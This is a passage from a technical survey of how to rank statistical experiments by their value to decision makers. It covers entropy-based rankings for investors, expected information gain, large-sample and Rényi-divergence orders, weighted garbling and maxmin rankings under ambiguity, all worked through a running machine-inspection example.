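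For the value description, they take any set of functions of beliefs and rank E above F if every function in the set has at least as high an average over the posteriors of E as over those of F. For the information description, they take any set of permitted steps from one belief to a distribution of new beliefs, and rank E above F if such steps lead from the posteriors of F to those of E. They prove that an order has both descriptions if and only if it comes from a set of functions closed under taking the maximum, meaning that the set also contains the belief-by-belief maximum of any two of its functions. Equivalently, the order comes from a set of steps in which any two permitted steps in a row make another permitted step.

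The condition on maxima rules out Lehmann's order if beliefs follow Bayes' rule. A problem with only one action is always monotone, and its value function is linear. Suppose one action yields 2 if the fault is minor and −1 otherwise, and another always yields 0. The maximum of their value functions is the value function of the bet on a minor fault, which is not a monotone problem. Every decision problem's value function can be built by taking repeated maxima of linear functions, so a Blackwell-consistent order that respects Bayes' rule must include every decision problem. Such an order can rank fewer pairs than the Blackwell order, for example when only information that keeps certain facts private is permitted, but it cannot rank more.

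Kim's monotone quasi-garbling is an operation on information, but it does not contradict this theorem, because the clerk in the example alters reports according to the machine's true condition, whereas the steps that Yang and Yang allow depend only on the current belief. So a comparison limited to monotone problems can rank the two inspectors, even though no belief-to-belief transition consistent with Bayes' rule turns the careless inspector's posteriors into the careful one's.

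## A complete ranking for a class of investors

Lehmann's order and Chen's two orders compare more pairs of experiments than Blackwell's does, but still leave some pairs uncompared. In *Entropy and the value of information for investors*, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2013) give a complete ranking for a large class of investors. They rank experiments by the expected fall in entropy, which places Test A above Test B at an even prior. The ranking is complete partly because they limit the class and partly because they require a weaker kind of agreement, under which some investors in the class can still prefer Test B.

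### The investors and their investments

An investor has wealth w and a utility function U that increases with money and is the same in every state. The investor picks one investment from a set that always includes doing nothing. An investment adds x(θ) to wealth in state θ, where x(θ) may be negative but never less than −w.

The first restriction is *no arbitrage*. At the prior, no available investment has a positive expected profit:

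Σ_θ p(θ) x(θ) ≤ 0

A risk-averse or risk-neutral investor with no further information therefore has no reason to invest. If the machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, buying it at 0.5 or more satisfies this condition. Buying it at 0.4 gives an expected profit of 0.1, so the buyer in the running example is outside the class.

The second restriction is *ruin aversion*, which means that U falls without limit as wealth nears zero. Logarithmic utility has this property, but square-root utility does not. A ruin-averse investor refuses any investment that carries a positive chance of losing all their wealth.

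Cabrales and colleagues also assume that relative risk aversion, −zU″(z)/U′(z) at wealth z, never falls as wealth rises. Then an investor is ruin-averse exactly when relative risk aversion is at least 1 at every level of wealth. Logarithmic utility has relative risk aversion of exactly 1, so an investor with this utility is the least risk-averse member of the class.

These restrictions follow from two requirements on how information should matter. The first is that nobody invests without information. The second concerns experiments that never make the investor certain of the state. For each investor, all such experiments must be worthless at some level of wealth and for some set of investments with a possible gain in every state. Suppose the only bets on the machine put the investor's whole fortune at stake. Test B is then worthless to a ruin-averse investor because it always leaves some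 doubt, while Test A is valuable because it sometimes leaves none. Cabrales and colleagues prove that only the no-arbitrage investments and the ruin-averse investors meet both requirements.

### What it means for one experiment to dominate another

Before investing, the investor can buy an experiment at a price c, and rejects it if c is above the investor's buying price.

All investors in the class reject an experiment at wealth w and price c below w if none of them would buy it, whatever no-arbitrage investments they have. Experiment E *investment-dominates* experiment F if they all reject F at every wealth and price at which they all reject E. In other words, at any given wealth, the highest price that anyone in the class would pay for E is at least as high as for F. The theorem is that E investment-dominates F if and only if the expected fall in entropy from E is at least as large as that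 from F.

### Why the logarithmic investor settles the ranking

The proof first shows that nobody in the class would pay more for an experiment than a logarithmic investor who can choose among all the no-arbitrage investments. Take any ruin-averse utility function U and the investor's present wealth w. Because relative risk aversion is at least 1, integrating twice gives, for every final wealth z,

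U(z) − U(w) ≤ w U′(w) (ln z − ln w)

So if we rescale U to have the same value and slope as the logarithm at w, U lies on or below the logarithm everywhere else. Therefore, if any plan for using the experiment, with the price already deducted from z, gives the logarithmic investor lower expected utility than keeping the money, it does so for the other investor too. Having more investments to choose from can only help, so if the logarithmic investor rejects an experiment even with access to all of them, every investor in the class rejects it.

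The second step works out what the experiment is worth to this investor. At belief q, the best investment leaves final wealth in state θ of

(w − c) q(θ)/p(θ)

The investor can get this by betting at fair odds, dividing the money among the states in proportion to their posterior probabilities. After a pass on Test B, the investor bets three quarters of the money on "sound" and one quarter on "faulty". Each dollar bet on the true state returns two dollars, so the money grows by half if the machine is sound and shrinks by half if it is faulty. After a certificate from Test A, the investor bets everything on "sound" and doubles the money.

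The expected logarithm of wealth rises by Σ q(θ) log(q(θ)/p(θ)), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. Averaged over the signals, it equals I(E), the expected fall in entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the investor buys if

I(E) ≥ log₂(w/(w − c))

and the highest acceptable price is w(1 − 2^(−I(E))). The table gives the figures for an even prior and wealth of $10,000.

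| | Expected fall in entropy | Highest price anyone would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.425 bits | $2,553 |
| Test B | 0.189 bits | $1,226 |
| Perfect test | 1 bit | $5,000 |

At $2,000, some investor with $10,000 would buy Test A but none would buy Test B. Whenever F reduces entropy more than E, there is a price at which some investor would buy F but none would buy E, so only this ranking fits the definition. The ranking is the same at every level of wealth, and it also covers investors with different amounts of wealth if the price is a fixed share of each one's wealth. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already connected entropy with a logarithmic investor in 1971. The new step was to show that no investor in the class would pay more than the logarithmic one.

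### Investors who prefer the lower-ranked test

An investor has logarithmic utility and $10,000, and the only available bet wins $300 if the machine is faulty and loses $400 if it is sound. At an even prior the expected profit is −$50, so the bet satisfies the no-arbitrage condition.

With Test A, this investor bets only when the test finds a fault, which happens one time in six. After an unclear result the chance of a fault is 4/7, so the expected profit is zero and a risk-averse person declines. With Test B, the investor bets after a fail, which happens half the time, and wins three times out of four. The investor's buying price is about $49 for Test A and $60 for Test B, so at $55 the investor buys Test B, even though it ranks lower, and rejects Test A.

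Test A loses its advantage here because the stake is small. Someone who can bet any amount at fair odds bets everything when certain of the outcome and doubles their money. With the stake fixed at a few hundred dollars, Test B's higher detection rate matters more. It detects three in four faulty machines, while Test A detects one in three.

The ranking is complete even though the investors disagree, because it compares only the highest price anyone in the class would pay for each test at a given level of wealth. Any class of choosers has such a price for each test, and two prices can always be compared. The restrictions on the class determine who would pay the most. If the class also included risk-neutral investors, they would pay the most, since they would bet everything on the more probable state after every result. They would pay a third of their wealth for either test, so Tests A and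 B would tie.

The abstracts make the result sound stronger than it is. In the working paper's abstract, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2010) describe a single investor who, if he rejects E at some price, also rejects F at that price. In the published abstract, they say that if he is willing to buy F at some price, he is also willing to buy E at that price. These claims are equivalent for one investor with given investments, and the investor above is a counterexample to both. For the class as a whole, the published version has to mean that if some investor would buy F at a given price, then some investor, possibly a different one, would buy E at that price. The formal definition in both the 2010 and 2011 working papers makes this clear by referring to "all agents".

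One of Cabrales and colleagues' examples goes wrong in the same way. It has three equally likely states, such as a single fault in the engine, the gearbox or the pump. The first experiment shows whether the fault is in the pump. The second gives a signal that occurs always with an engine fault, one time in ten with a gearbox fault and never with a pump fault. The first reduces entropy by 0.92 bits on average and the second by 0.79, so they conclude that the first is more valuable for every investment problem and every utility function in the class. But suppose the only investment gains $1 if the fault is in the engine and loses $1 if it is in the gearbox. The first experiment never separates those two cases, so it is worthless to this investor, while the signal from the second makes the investment attractive.

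### Why the ranking needs a prior

Cabrales and colleagues also prove that no single numerical index can represent investment dominance at every prior. Their proof uses two experiments on three states whose order reverses when the prior changes. A change of prior also reverses the order of two experiments on two states, the fault-finder, which flags one in three faulty machines, and the certifier, which certifies one in three sound ones.

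| Prior probability of sound | Fault-finder | Certifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.102 bits | 0.170 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.191 bits | 0.191 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.170 bits | 0.102 bits |

When 80 per cent of machines are sound, a winning bet at fair odds returns $5 per dollar on a faulty machine but only $1.25 on a sound one. News of a fault is rare, but it allows a much more profitable bet.

Some pairs keep the same order at every prior strictly between 0 and 1. Test A, for example, always has a larger expected fall in entropy than Test B, so the logarithmic investor would always pay more for it. Requiring dominance at every prior therefore ranks some pairs that the Blackwell order leaves unranked, but the ranking is still partial.

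### Pricing the purchase instead of the experiment

In *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases*, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2017) later ranked experiments paired with their prices. They kept the no-arbitrage investments, but allowed negative wealth and included all strictly risk-averse investors.

With these investments, risk aversion has a steady effect on the demand for information. If one investor is less risk-averse than another, whatever wealth each has, then the first accepts every purchase that the second accepts. This fits the earlier result for people who would reject an investment without information. Cabrales and colleagues then call one purchase more valuable than another if, whenever some investor accepts the second, every investor who is less risk-averse in this sense accepts the first. This ranking is complete too, and it comes from the number

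N = −(1/c) ln Σ_s π(s) exp(−d(p, q_s)), where d(p, q) = Σ_θ p(θ) ln(p(θ)/q(θ))

This divergence takes the prior and the posterior in the opposite order from the one that gives entropy. N is the absolute risk aversion, 1/ρ, of the investor with exponential utility who is indifferent to the purchase. An investor rejects the purchase if their risk aversion is always above N and accepts it if their risk aversion never exceeds N. Halving the price doubles N, so exponential investors up to twice as risk-averse will accept the purchase.

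At an even prior, N is 0.549/c for Test A and 0.144/c for Test B. An investor with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $3,000 would therefore pay up to $1,648 for Test A and $432 for Test B. Cabrales and colleagues also estimate the range of risk aversion among much of the population of rich countries. By their estimates, everyone in that range would buy a test like Test B for less than about $290, and nobody would pay more than about $80,000.

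The two rankings can disagree even at equal prices. The scanner identifies the faulty part half the time and otherwise shows nothing, while the mechanic always rules out one of the two sound parts. The scanner lowers entropy by 0.79 bits and the mechanic by 0.58, so the scanner is first in the 2013 ranking. N is 0.693/c for the scanner and infinite for the mechanic, so the mechanic is first in the 2017 ranking. An investor who can go into debt can promise unlimited payments in the case the mechanic has ruled out, and use the proceeds to buy gains in the other two cases. An investor who can lose no more than their current wealth can increase it by at most half. The choice between the two rankings therefore depends largely on whether investors can risk more than they own.

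### Expected information gain in statistics

Statisticians have ranked experiments by the expected fall in entropy, now called *expected information gain*, since the 1950s. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed the measure for experiments whose aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Lindley also used it to compare some pairs of experiments without specifying a prior, as one can with Tests A and B, and contrasted this method with Blackwell's. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) notes that Lindley offered the measure as a criterion for choosing designs, not as the utility in a formal decision problem.

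The decision problem came from Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. A scientist usually has no clear idea of the utility of the results, so Bernardo took the scientist's action to be a report of a probability distribution r over the states. An online commentary with the same title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, sets out the argument. The utility must be *proper*, which means that the scientist does best by reporting the posterior honestly. It must also be *local*, which means that it depends only on the probability that the report gave to the true state. If the utility is smooth as well, it must have the form

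u(r, θ) = k log r(θ) + g(θ)

with k positive. The term g(θ) is a side bet that no report affects, so it drops out of the value of information, and what remains is k times the expected fall in entropy.

An investor with logarithmic utility faces the same problem. If the investor puts a share q(θ) of the money on each state θ, the logarithm of final wealth is log q(θ) plus a term that depends only on the state. Dividing the money in proportion to one's beliefs therefore amounts to reporting those beliefs.

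Bernardo's argument relies mostly on locality, which is harder to justify than honesty, as the commentary concedes. With only two states, locality has no force, because the probability of one state fixes that of the other. The Brier score is then also proper and local, so the argument doesn't single out entropy for a machine that is either sound or faulty. With three or more states it does, but only by ignoring how far apart the states are. For the machine worth 0, 1 or 10 with equal probability, the test that reveals only whether it is worth 10 and the test that reveals only whether it is worth 0 each lower entropy by 0.92 bits. But the first is worth three times as much as the second to the valuer who minimises squared error.

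DeGroot argued in *Changes in Utility as Information* that measures of information that seem to depend only on beliefs are not really different from those that depend on utilities, because choosing a convex function of beliefs amounts to choosing a decision problem. Bernardo's problem, which Good had already discussed in 1969, leads to entropy. A bet on which state is true leads to the probability of the most likely state, and Tests A and B tie at 0.75 on that measure. DeGroot also corrected a claim, found in Lindley's paper among others, that only the entropy measure adds up across successive observations. The value of information in any decision problem also adds up in expectation.

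Expected information gain is now a standard objective in Bayesian experimental design, as *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes. It suits a scientist who can't foresee how people will use the results. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) makes DeGroot's point about this practice: whoever picks an uncertainty measure implicitly picks a set of decision problems and assumes that the person who acts on the results will face one of them. A scientist who designs by entropy would rate the two tests of the machine worth 0, 1 or 10 equally, even if the results were going to the valuer.

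## Rankings when an experiment can be repeated

A buyer with enough time can run the same test on the same machine several times. Suppose the runs are independent given the state, so passing Test B once doesn't make a faulty machine more likely to pass it again. The table gives the values at an even prior and a price of 0.4, where a perfect test is worth 0.300.

| Number of runs | Test A | Test B |
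|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.194 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.248 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.278 |

At this price, Test B is better if the buyer can run a test only once, and Test A is better if the buyer can run it two or more times. With two or more runs, Test A is at least as good as Test B at every price, so it ranks above Test B in the Blackwell order. Two runs of Test A leave doubt only if both are unclear, which puts the belief at 0.36. Since that is the only posterior other than 0 and 1, comparing the tests at a price of 0.36 is enough to rank them for all decisions. At that price, two runs of Test A are worth 0.240 and two runs of Test B are worth 0.221. For three runs, the price to check is the belief after three unclear results, and there Test A is worth 0.308 and Test B 0.274. Any larger number of runs splits into groups of two and three, and a clerk who can use Test A's results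 to imitate Test B's in each group can do so for all the runs together.

In 1951, Blackwell asked whether two experiments that cannot be ranked when each is run once could be ranked when each is repeated. Tamuz credits Charles Stein with the first example, from the same year.

### How fast errors disappear

With many runs, the buyer's loss compared with a perfect test comes from rare mistakes. At a price of 0.4 it is

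0.2 × (chance of buying a faulty machine) + 0.3 × (chance of refusing a sound one)

A different price or prior would change the weights 0.2 and 0.3. Both chances fall towards zero as the runs accumulate, at a rate that depends only on the test.

To see why, let the evidence in a signal s be ln(E(s | sound)/E(s | faulty)). A pass on Test B carries evidence of ln 3, or about 1.10, and a fail carries −1.10. The evidence from independent runs adds up, and the buyer buys if the total is above a threshold z, which depends on the price and the prior. For a faulty machine the total falls by 0.55 per run on average, so a mistake requires an unusual run of luck. For any t between 0 and 1, the chance that the total still ends above z after n runs is at most

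e^(−tz) × M(t)ⁿ, where M(t) = Σ_s E(s | sound)^t E(s | faulty)^(1−t)

The chance of refusing a sound machine has the same bound with e^((1−t)z) in place of e^(−tz). The price and prior affect only the first factor, which does not depend on n. The tightest bound uses the t that minimizes M(t), and a 1938 theorem of Harald Cramér implies that the true chances fall at the same exponential rate as this bound.

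Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, call this smallest value the *efficiency index* ρ of the experiment. The *Chernoff information* is −ln ρ, so a more informative experiment has a lower index and higher Chernoff information. They assume finitely many states and actions and no signal that rules out a state. The difference in expected utility between perfect information and n observations is then close to kρⁿ/√n for large n, where k depends on both the decision problem and the experiment. If E has a lower index than F, then in every such problem n observations of E are worth more than n observations of F once n is large enough. Only experiments with the same index remain unranked.

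Test B has an index of 0.866, so after many runs, each extra run removes about 13 per cent of the remaining loss. Test A falls outside their model because it can rule out a state, but its loss is easy to calculate. With two or more runs, the buyer errs only if a sound machine gives an unclear result every time, so each extra run halves the loss.

With more than two states, Moscarini and Smith calculate an index for each pair of states and prove that the pair hardest to tell apart determines the ranking. The careful inspector passes 90 per cent of sound machines, 50 per cent of slightly faulty ones and 10 per cent of badly faulty ones, and the index of his hardest pair is 0.894. The careless inspector passes 80, 51 and 20 per cent, and his index is 0.952. The careful inspector's index is lower, so he is better for any decision after enough independent visits, including the bet on a minor fault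 that kept the Blackwell order from ranking the two. One visit from him is useless for that bet, but one pass and one fail in two visits suggest a minor fault. For the same bet, two visits are worth 0.213 from the careful inspector and 0.120 from the careless one.

The same formula implies that if each observation costs a small amount c in units of utility, the best number to buy is roughly ln c / ln ρ. For Test B, each tenfold fall in the cost adds about 16 observations. At the same cost, people buy fewer observations of a better experiment because the value of another observation falls faster.

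### Crowd labels and expert labels

*Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of buying labels to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A label from a crowd is right with probability 0.75, so it has the same table as Test B. A label from the expert pool is blank with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is right with probability 0.999.

With twenty labels, the chance of a wrong answer is 0.9 per cent for the crowd and 6.1 per cent for the experts. Nearly all of the experts' errors occur when all twenty labels are blank and the chooser has to guess, which happens with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent.

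The Chernoff information of a crowd label is −ln 0.866 = 0.144. For an expert-pool label, M is smallest at t = 1/2, where it equals 0.9 + 0.1 × 2√(0.999 × 0.001) = 0.906, so the Chernoff information is 0.098. Better experts would not help much, because the blanks alone contribute 0.9 to M at every t. If experts supply no more than about 13 per cent of the labels, the crowd is better when the sample size is fixed and large, however accurate the experts are.

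The number of crowd labels needed depends on the decision problem. Suppose a machine costs only 0.01, so the buyer refuses it only if almost certain that it is faulty. Four "faulty" labels from the crowd lower the buyer's belief that the machine works from 0.5 to 0.012. This is not low enough for the buyer to refuse, so four crowd labels have no value in this problem. A single label from the expert pool has some value, because a "faulty" label from an expert lowers the belief to 0.001.

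Collecting more labels does not remove the difficulty. If all n labels say "faulty", the odds that the machine is faulty are 3ⁿ to 1 with crowd labels and 999ⁿ to 1 with expert-pool labels. So for every n, there is a price low enough that n crowd labels are worthless but n expert-pool labels are not. Moscarini and Smith's ranking implies that in each of these problems the crowd is better once the sample is large enough, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them.

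### One sample size for every problem

A stricter ranking requires a single threshold sample size that works for every decision problem. Azrieli (2014), in *Comment on "The Law of Large Demand for Information"*, calls E *eventually Blackwell sufficient* for F if, for every large enough n, n observations of E rank above n observations of F in the Blackwell order. He shows that this ranking lies strictly between Blackwell's and Moscarini and Smith's. Tests A and B are a counterexample to Moscarini and Smith's earlier claim that if the Blackwell order does not rank two experiments, it does not rank samples of equal size from them either.

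In one of Azrieli's examples, one experiment reveals the state half the time and nothing otherwise, while a second always gives an answer, which is right 90 per cent of the time. For someone who has to guess the state, the second is better with one, seven or nine observations, and the first is better with six, eight, or any number from ten on. The first is also eventually Blackwell sufficient for the second. Yet at an even prior, one observation of the second lowers entropy by 0.53 bits and one of the first by 0.50, so the entropy ranking for investors would place the second higher.

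Azrieli left open how to recognise such pairs from a single observation of each. For two states, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, give the answer in terms of a family of measures due to Alfréd Rényi. The *Rényi divergence* of order t in state θ, where θ′ is the other state, is

R_t(θ) = (1/(t − 1)) ln Σ_s E(s | θ)^t E(s | θ′)^(1−t)

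for every positive t other than 1. At t = 1 the formula has a limit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the signal probabilities in θ from those in θ′, which is the average evidence per observation for θ when θ is true. As t grows without limit, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio in favour of θ that any signal can give. For t between 0 and 1, the sum is the M(t) of the error bound. Chernoff information uses only its smallest value, while Mu and colleagues need the whole curve.

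*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back* proves that E dominates F in large samples exactly when E has the larger Rényi divergence at every order and in both states. The theorem assumes that no signal rules out a state, and that the largest likelihood ratio differs between the two experiments, as does the smallest. The result still holds if only the better experiment can rule out a state, as Test A can.

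The condition is necessary because each Rényi divergence measures the value of an experiment in some decision problem with infinitely many actions. For t above 1 and an even prior, the value function is 2q^t(1 − q)^(1−t) and the experiment's value is e^((t−1)R_t). Divergences of independent observations add, so n observations multiply R_t by n, and repetition never changes the ranking in this problem. If F has the larger divergence at some order, there is a problem in which F is more valuable however many times both experiments are repeated. Moscarini and Smith's ranking excludes these problems by allowing only finitely many actions. Mu and colleagues show that if these problems are included, the two rankings coincide except in cases of ties.

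The crowd has larger Rényi divergences than the expert pool at low orders and smaller ones at high orders, so this ranking does not order them. Test A has larger divergences than Test B at every order t. Test A's divergences are infinite when t is 1 or more, and when t is below 1, M(t) is at most 2/3 for Test A but at least 0.866 for Test B. The smallest ratio of one experiment's divergences to another's, taken across orders, gives the rate at which runs of one can replace runs of the other in large samples. For Test A and Test B this ratio is about 3.75, so in large samples one run of Test A is worth at least about 3.75 runs of Test B for any decision.

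Mu and colleagues also give a loose bound, 8b²/η³, on the sample size after which the ranking holds. Here b is the most evidence that one signal can carry, and η measures how clearly the divergences differ. With b = 1.1 and η = 0.1, the bound is about 9,700 observations. They also show that E has larger divergences than F if and only if adding some independent third experiment to both would make E rank above F in the Blackwell order. A buyer who already has other evidence may therefore be able to rank two tests that would be incomparable on their own.

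*Matrix majorization in large samples* (2023) extends the criterion to any finite number of states. *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions* (2024) describes the quantities involved as versions of Rényi divergences that compare all the states at once, with one exponent per state.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In all these comparisons, the chooser fixes the number of observations in advance. An online platform that tests two versions of a page can instead extend the test if the first results are inconclusive. Li and Liu show that the option to extend can reverse a ranking.

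Suppose the chooser can stop after any label, as long as the average number of labels is at most twenty. The best rule is to stop when one answer leads by a set number of labels. With the crowd, this lead is ten, which takes twenty labels on average and gives odds of 3¹⁰ to 1. With the expert pool, the lead is two expert labels, which gives odds of 999² to 1. Reaching that lead takes slightly more than twenty labels on average, so the chooser must stop at the first expert label in about one of every 250 cases. Most of the errors come from those cases.

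| | Crowd | Expert pool |
|---|---|---|
| Error with exactly twenty labels | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Error with twenty labels on average | 0.0017% | 0.0005% |
| Chernoff information per label | 0.144 | 0.098 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence per label | 0.55 | 0.69 |

A blank label does little harm to someone who can buy another. By Wald's identity, the average total evidence at stopping is the average evidence per label times the average number of labels. The average evidence per label is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.5 × ln 3 = 0.55 for the crowd and 0.1 × 0.998 × ln 999 = 0.69 for the expert pool. Twenty labels therefore yield an average of about 11 units of evidence from the crowd and nearly 14 from the experts. At this rate of blanks, the experts provide more evidence per label than the crowd if their non-blank labels are right more than about 99.6 per cent of the time.

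Li and Liu define two rankings for choosers who can stop observing at any time. E *large-budget dominates* F if, above some average number of observations that is the same for all decision problems, E is always worth at least as much as F. E *small-cost dominates* F if, in each problem, E is worth at least as much as F after subtracting the cost of the observations, provided each observation is cheap enough. This price threshold may depend on the problem, because a cost that is trivial when buying a factory may be large when buying a drill.

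They prove that the two rankings agree, except in cases of ties, and that E ranks above F exactly when E has the larger Kullback–Leibler divergence for every ordered pair of states. With K states, there are K(K − 1) inequalities to check. The order within a pair matters because evidence for θ over θ′ when θ is true can accumulate faster than evidence for θ′ over θ when θ′ is true.

To see why every inequality is necessary, suppose each observation costs c and there are only two states, i and j. A chooser who can stop at will keeps going until the chance of error is about as small as c, which takes about ln(1/c) units of evidence. If D_ij is the divergence of state i from state j, the loss compared with free perfect information is close to

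c ln(1/c) × (p(i)/D_ij + p(j)/D_ji)

For a chooser who is nearly sure of state i, only D_ij matters, so an experiment with a smaller D_ij gives lower expected utility.

The proof that the inequalities are sufficient shows how to replace F with E. A stopping rule on E can reproduce the results of any stopping rule on F, with exactly the same probabilities in each state. Suppose the rule on F uses T observations on average in state i. For each other state, divide F's divergence by E's, and let r be the largest of these ratios. Then E needs at most rT observations on average, plus an amount proportional to √T. For the labels, r is 0.55/0.69, or about 0.8. A rule that uses 10,000 crowd labels can therefore run on about 8,000 expert-pool labels, plus some extra labels whose share of the total shrinks as the total grows.

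Many pairs of experiments remain unranked because each can provide evidence faster in a different state. Suppose one test flags 40 per cent of faulty machines and 1 per cent of sound ones, while another certifies 40 per cent of sound machines and 1 per cent of faulty ones. The flagging test supplies 1.18 units of evidence per run when the machine is faulty but only 0.46 when it is sound, and the certifying test does the opposite. A buyer who expects a sound machine should choose the certifying test, which will usually need fewer runs, and one who expects a faulty machine should choose the flagging test. When some of the divergences are equal, an experiment whose divergences are all at least as large as another's may still not dominate it at large budgets, and no full criterion for such cases is known.

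The theorem again does not cover Test A, but repeating Test A can establish with certainty whether a machine is sound, which no finite number of runs of Test B can do. A buyer who repeats Test A until it gives a certificate or finds a fault needs, on average, two runs if the machine is sound and three if it is faulty, or 2.5 at an even prior.

### Weighted garbling

Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, loosen the garbling condition itself. F is a *weighted garbling* of E if there are weights w(s), none of them negative and the same in every state, and a clerk's rule M(t | s) such that

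F(t | θ) = Σ_s w(s) E(s | θ) M(t | s)

A weighted garbling with all weights equal to 1 is an ordinary garbling. The *size* β of a weighted garbling is the smallest possible value of its largest weight, and β is always at least 1.

Test B is a weighted garbling of Test A, with weight 5/4 on a found fault, 7/8 on an unclear result and 9/8 on a certificate. The reweighted test certifies 9/16 of sound machines and leaves 7/16 unclear, and it finds a fault in 5/12 of faulty machines and leaves 7/12 unclear. A clerk who writes "good" after every certificate and 3/7 of the unclear results then passes 3/4 of sound machines and 1/4 of faulty ones, the same rates as Test B. No other weights that reproduce Test B have a smaller maximum, so the size is 5/4.

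Kim and Obara prove that F is a weighted garbling of E of size β exactly when 1/β is the largest fraction such that E's value of information is at least that fraction of F's in every decision problem. Test A is therefore always worth at least 80 per cent as much as Test B. At an even prior, the ratio of Test A's value to Test B's is lowest at a price of 3/7, where the gains are 0.071 from Test A and 0.089 from Test B. Test B is not guaranteed any positive fraction of Test A's value, because at a price of 0.2 Test B is worthless and Test A is not.

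For finite experiments, F is a weighted garbling of E if and only if each of F's posteriors is a weighted average of E's. With two states, this means E's highest and lowest posteriors are at least as extreme as F's. How often the extreme posteriors occur affects only the size of the weighted garbling. The expert pool therefore ranks above the crowd, but a single expert-pool label is only guaranteed to be worth at least about a fifth as much as a crowd label.

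Rare but extreme beliefs are most useful to someone who can wait for them. Suppose a dealer offers a different machine each week at a price of 0.4, each machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the buyer wants only one. One inspector uses Test B. A second inspector, like the expert pool, gives a verdict only one week in ten, but that verdict is right with probability 0.999. If the buyer has only one week, Test B is worth 0.175 and the second inspector 0.120. But a buyer who uses Test B never buys a machine with more than a 3/4 chance of being sound, so the test's value cannot exceed 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 however long the buyer waits. The second inspector becomes more valuable than Test B when the buyer has 14 weeks, and is worth 0.564 when the buyer has a year.

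Kim and Obara prove a general version for states that change at random over time. The chooser runs the same experiment every period at no cost and must take one irreversible action by a deadline. They assume that no signal rules out a state, that neither experiment's extreme posteriors coincide with the limits of the other's, and that the initial belief is not more extreme than the beliefs the process can produce later. Under these assumptions, F is a weighted garbling of E exactly when, for every such process, there is a deadline beyond which E is at least as good as F in every decision problem.

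If the state never changes, the chooser loses nothing by waiting and might as well use every observation before acting, so the comparison is the one that Mu and colleagues studied. Dominance in large samples implies the weighted garbling order when there are two states, but not when there are three or more. The weighted garbling order does not imply dominance in large samples, and it can contradict Moscarini and Smith's ranking. For a machine that stays the same, enough crowd labels are more useful than an equal number of expert-pool labels in any one problem, but the expert pool is better for a buyer who sees a new machine every week and can wait.

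## Choosers with several priors or several utilities

So far, the buyer in the running example has had a single prior. Suppose instead that the buyer can say only that the probability of a sound machine is between 0.5 and 0.6, and has no reason to favour any figure in that range. The price is 0.40, and the buyer can still buy or refuse. Each prior in the range gives a complete ranking of the tests, so the buyer needs a rule for combining these rankings.

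### Unanimity

In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley proposed counting one option as better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every admitted prior. Under this rule, experiment E ranks above experiment F if E is worth at least as much as F for every admitted prior and utility function.

At this price the ranking of Tests A and B reverses at a prior of about 0.53, which lies inside the buyer's range, so the buyer cannot rank the tests. Under every prior in the range, either test is better than none and worse than a perfect test. The best action after each result is also the same for every prior in the range, so the choice of prior affects only which test to commission.

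Doubt about utilities can have the same effect. Suppose the prior is exactly 0.5 and a sound machine yields 0.6, but the buyer knows only that the loss from a faulty one is between 0.3 and 0.5. Test A is worth more than Test B if the loss is 0.3 (0.200 against 0.188), but less if the loss is 0.5 (0.150 against 0.163).

The unanimity rule gives a complete ranking when there is one prior and one utility function, and the Blackwell order when all possible priors and utilities are included. Since the rule often leaves a pair unranked, Bewley added that people keep what they have unless a change is better under every prior. A buyer who has already booked Test A or Test B would therefore keep that booking.

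### The worst case

The *maxmin* rule judges each plan by its lowest expected utility over the admitted priors and picks the plan for which this figure is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its axioms in 1989. Whitmeyer, following a 2012 paper by Boğaçhan Çelen, defines the maxmin value of an experiment as

T(E) = max_α min_p Σ_s Σ_θ p(θ) E(s | θ) u(α(s), θ)

where the plan α may choose actions at random and p ranges over the admitted priors. Each experiment gets one number, so the ranking is complete.

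| Range of priors | Unanimity | T(A) | T(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 to 0.50 | B above A | 0.126 | 0.131 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | no order | 0.167 | 0.175 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | A above B | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | no order | 0.090 | 0.065 |

In the second and fourth rows, the maxmin buyer ranks tests exactly as someone with the lowest prior in the range would, because a buyer does worst when sound machines are rare.

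In other problems the worst prior depends on the test. Suppose someone earns 1 for naming the machine's condition correctly and considers every prior from 0.3 to 0.7. Test B gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time at each of these priors. Test A does worst at a prior of 4/7, where it is right 71 per cent of the time. The mirror image of Test A, which treats sound machines as Test A treats faulty ones, also has a maxmin value of 0.71. A coin toss between Test A and its mirror image has a value of 0.75, so this ranking breaks the mixture condition, as the cautious buyer's did.

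The maxmin ranking respects the Blackwell order, a result that Wang (2022) credits to Çelen in *Informativeness orders over ambiguous experiments*. If F is a garbling of E, a chooser with E can imitate any plan for F in every state, so the worst case is no lower. Free information therefore cannot lower T. But this argument assumes that the chooser commits to a plan before seeing the signal.

### When free information lowers the worst case

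Suppose two workshops, North and South, each made ten machines. Ten of the twenty are sound, but the buyer does not know how many of these each workshop made. A coin toss picks a workshop, and the dealer offers the buyer one of its machines at random for 0.4. If a share x of North's machines is sound, then a share 1 − x of South's is. The machine on offer is therefore sound with probability 1/2 whatever x is, and buying it has an expected gain of 0.1.

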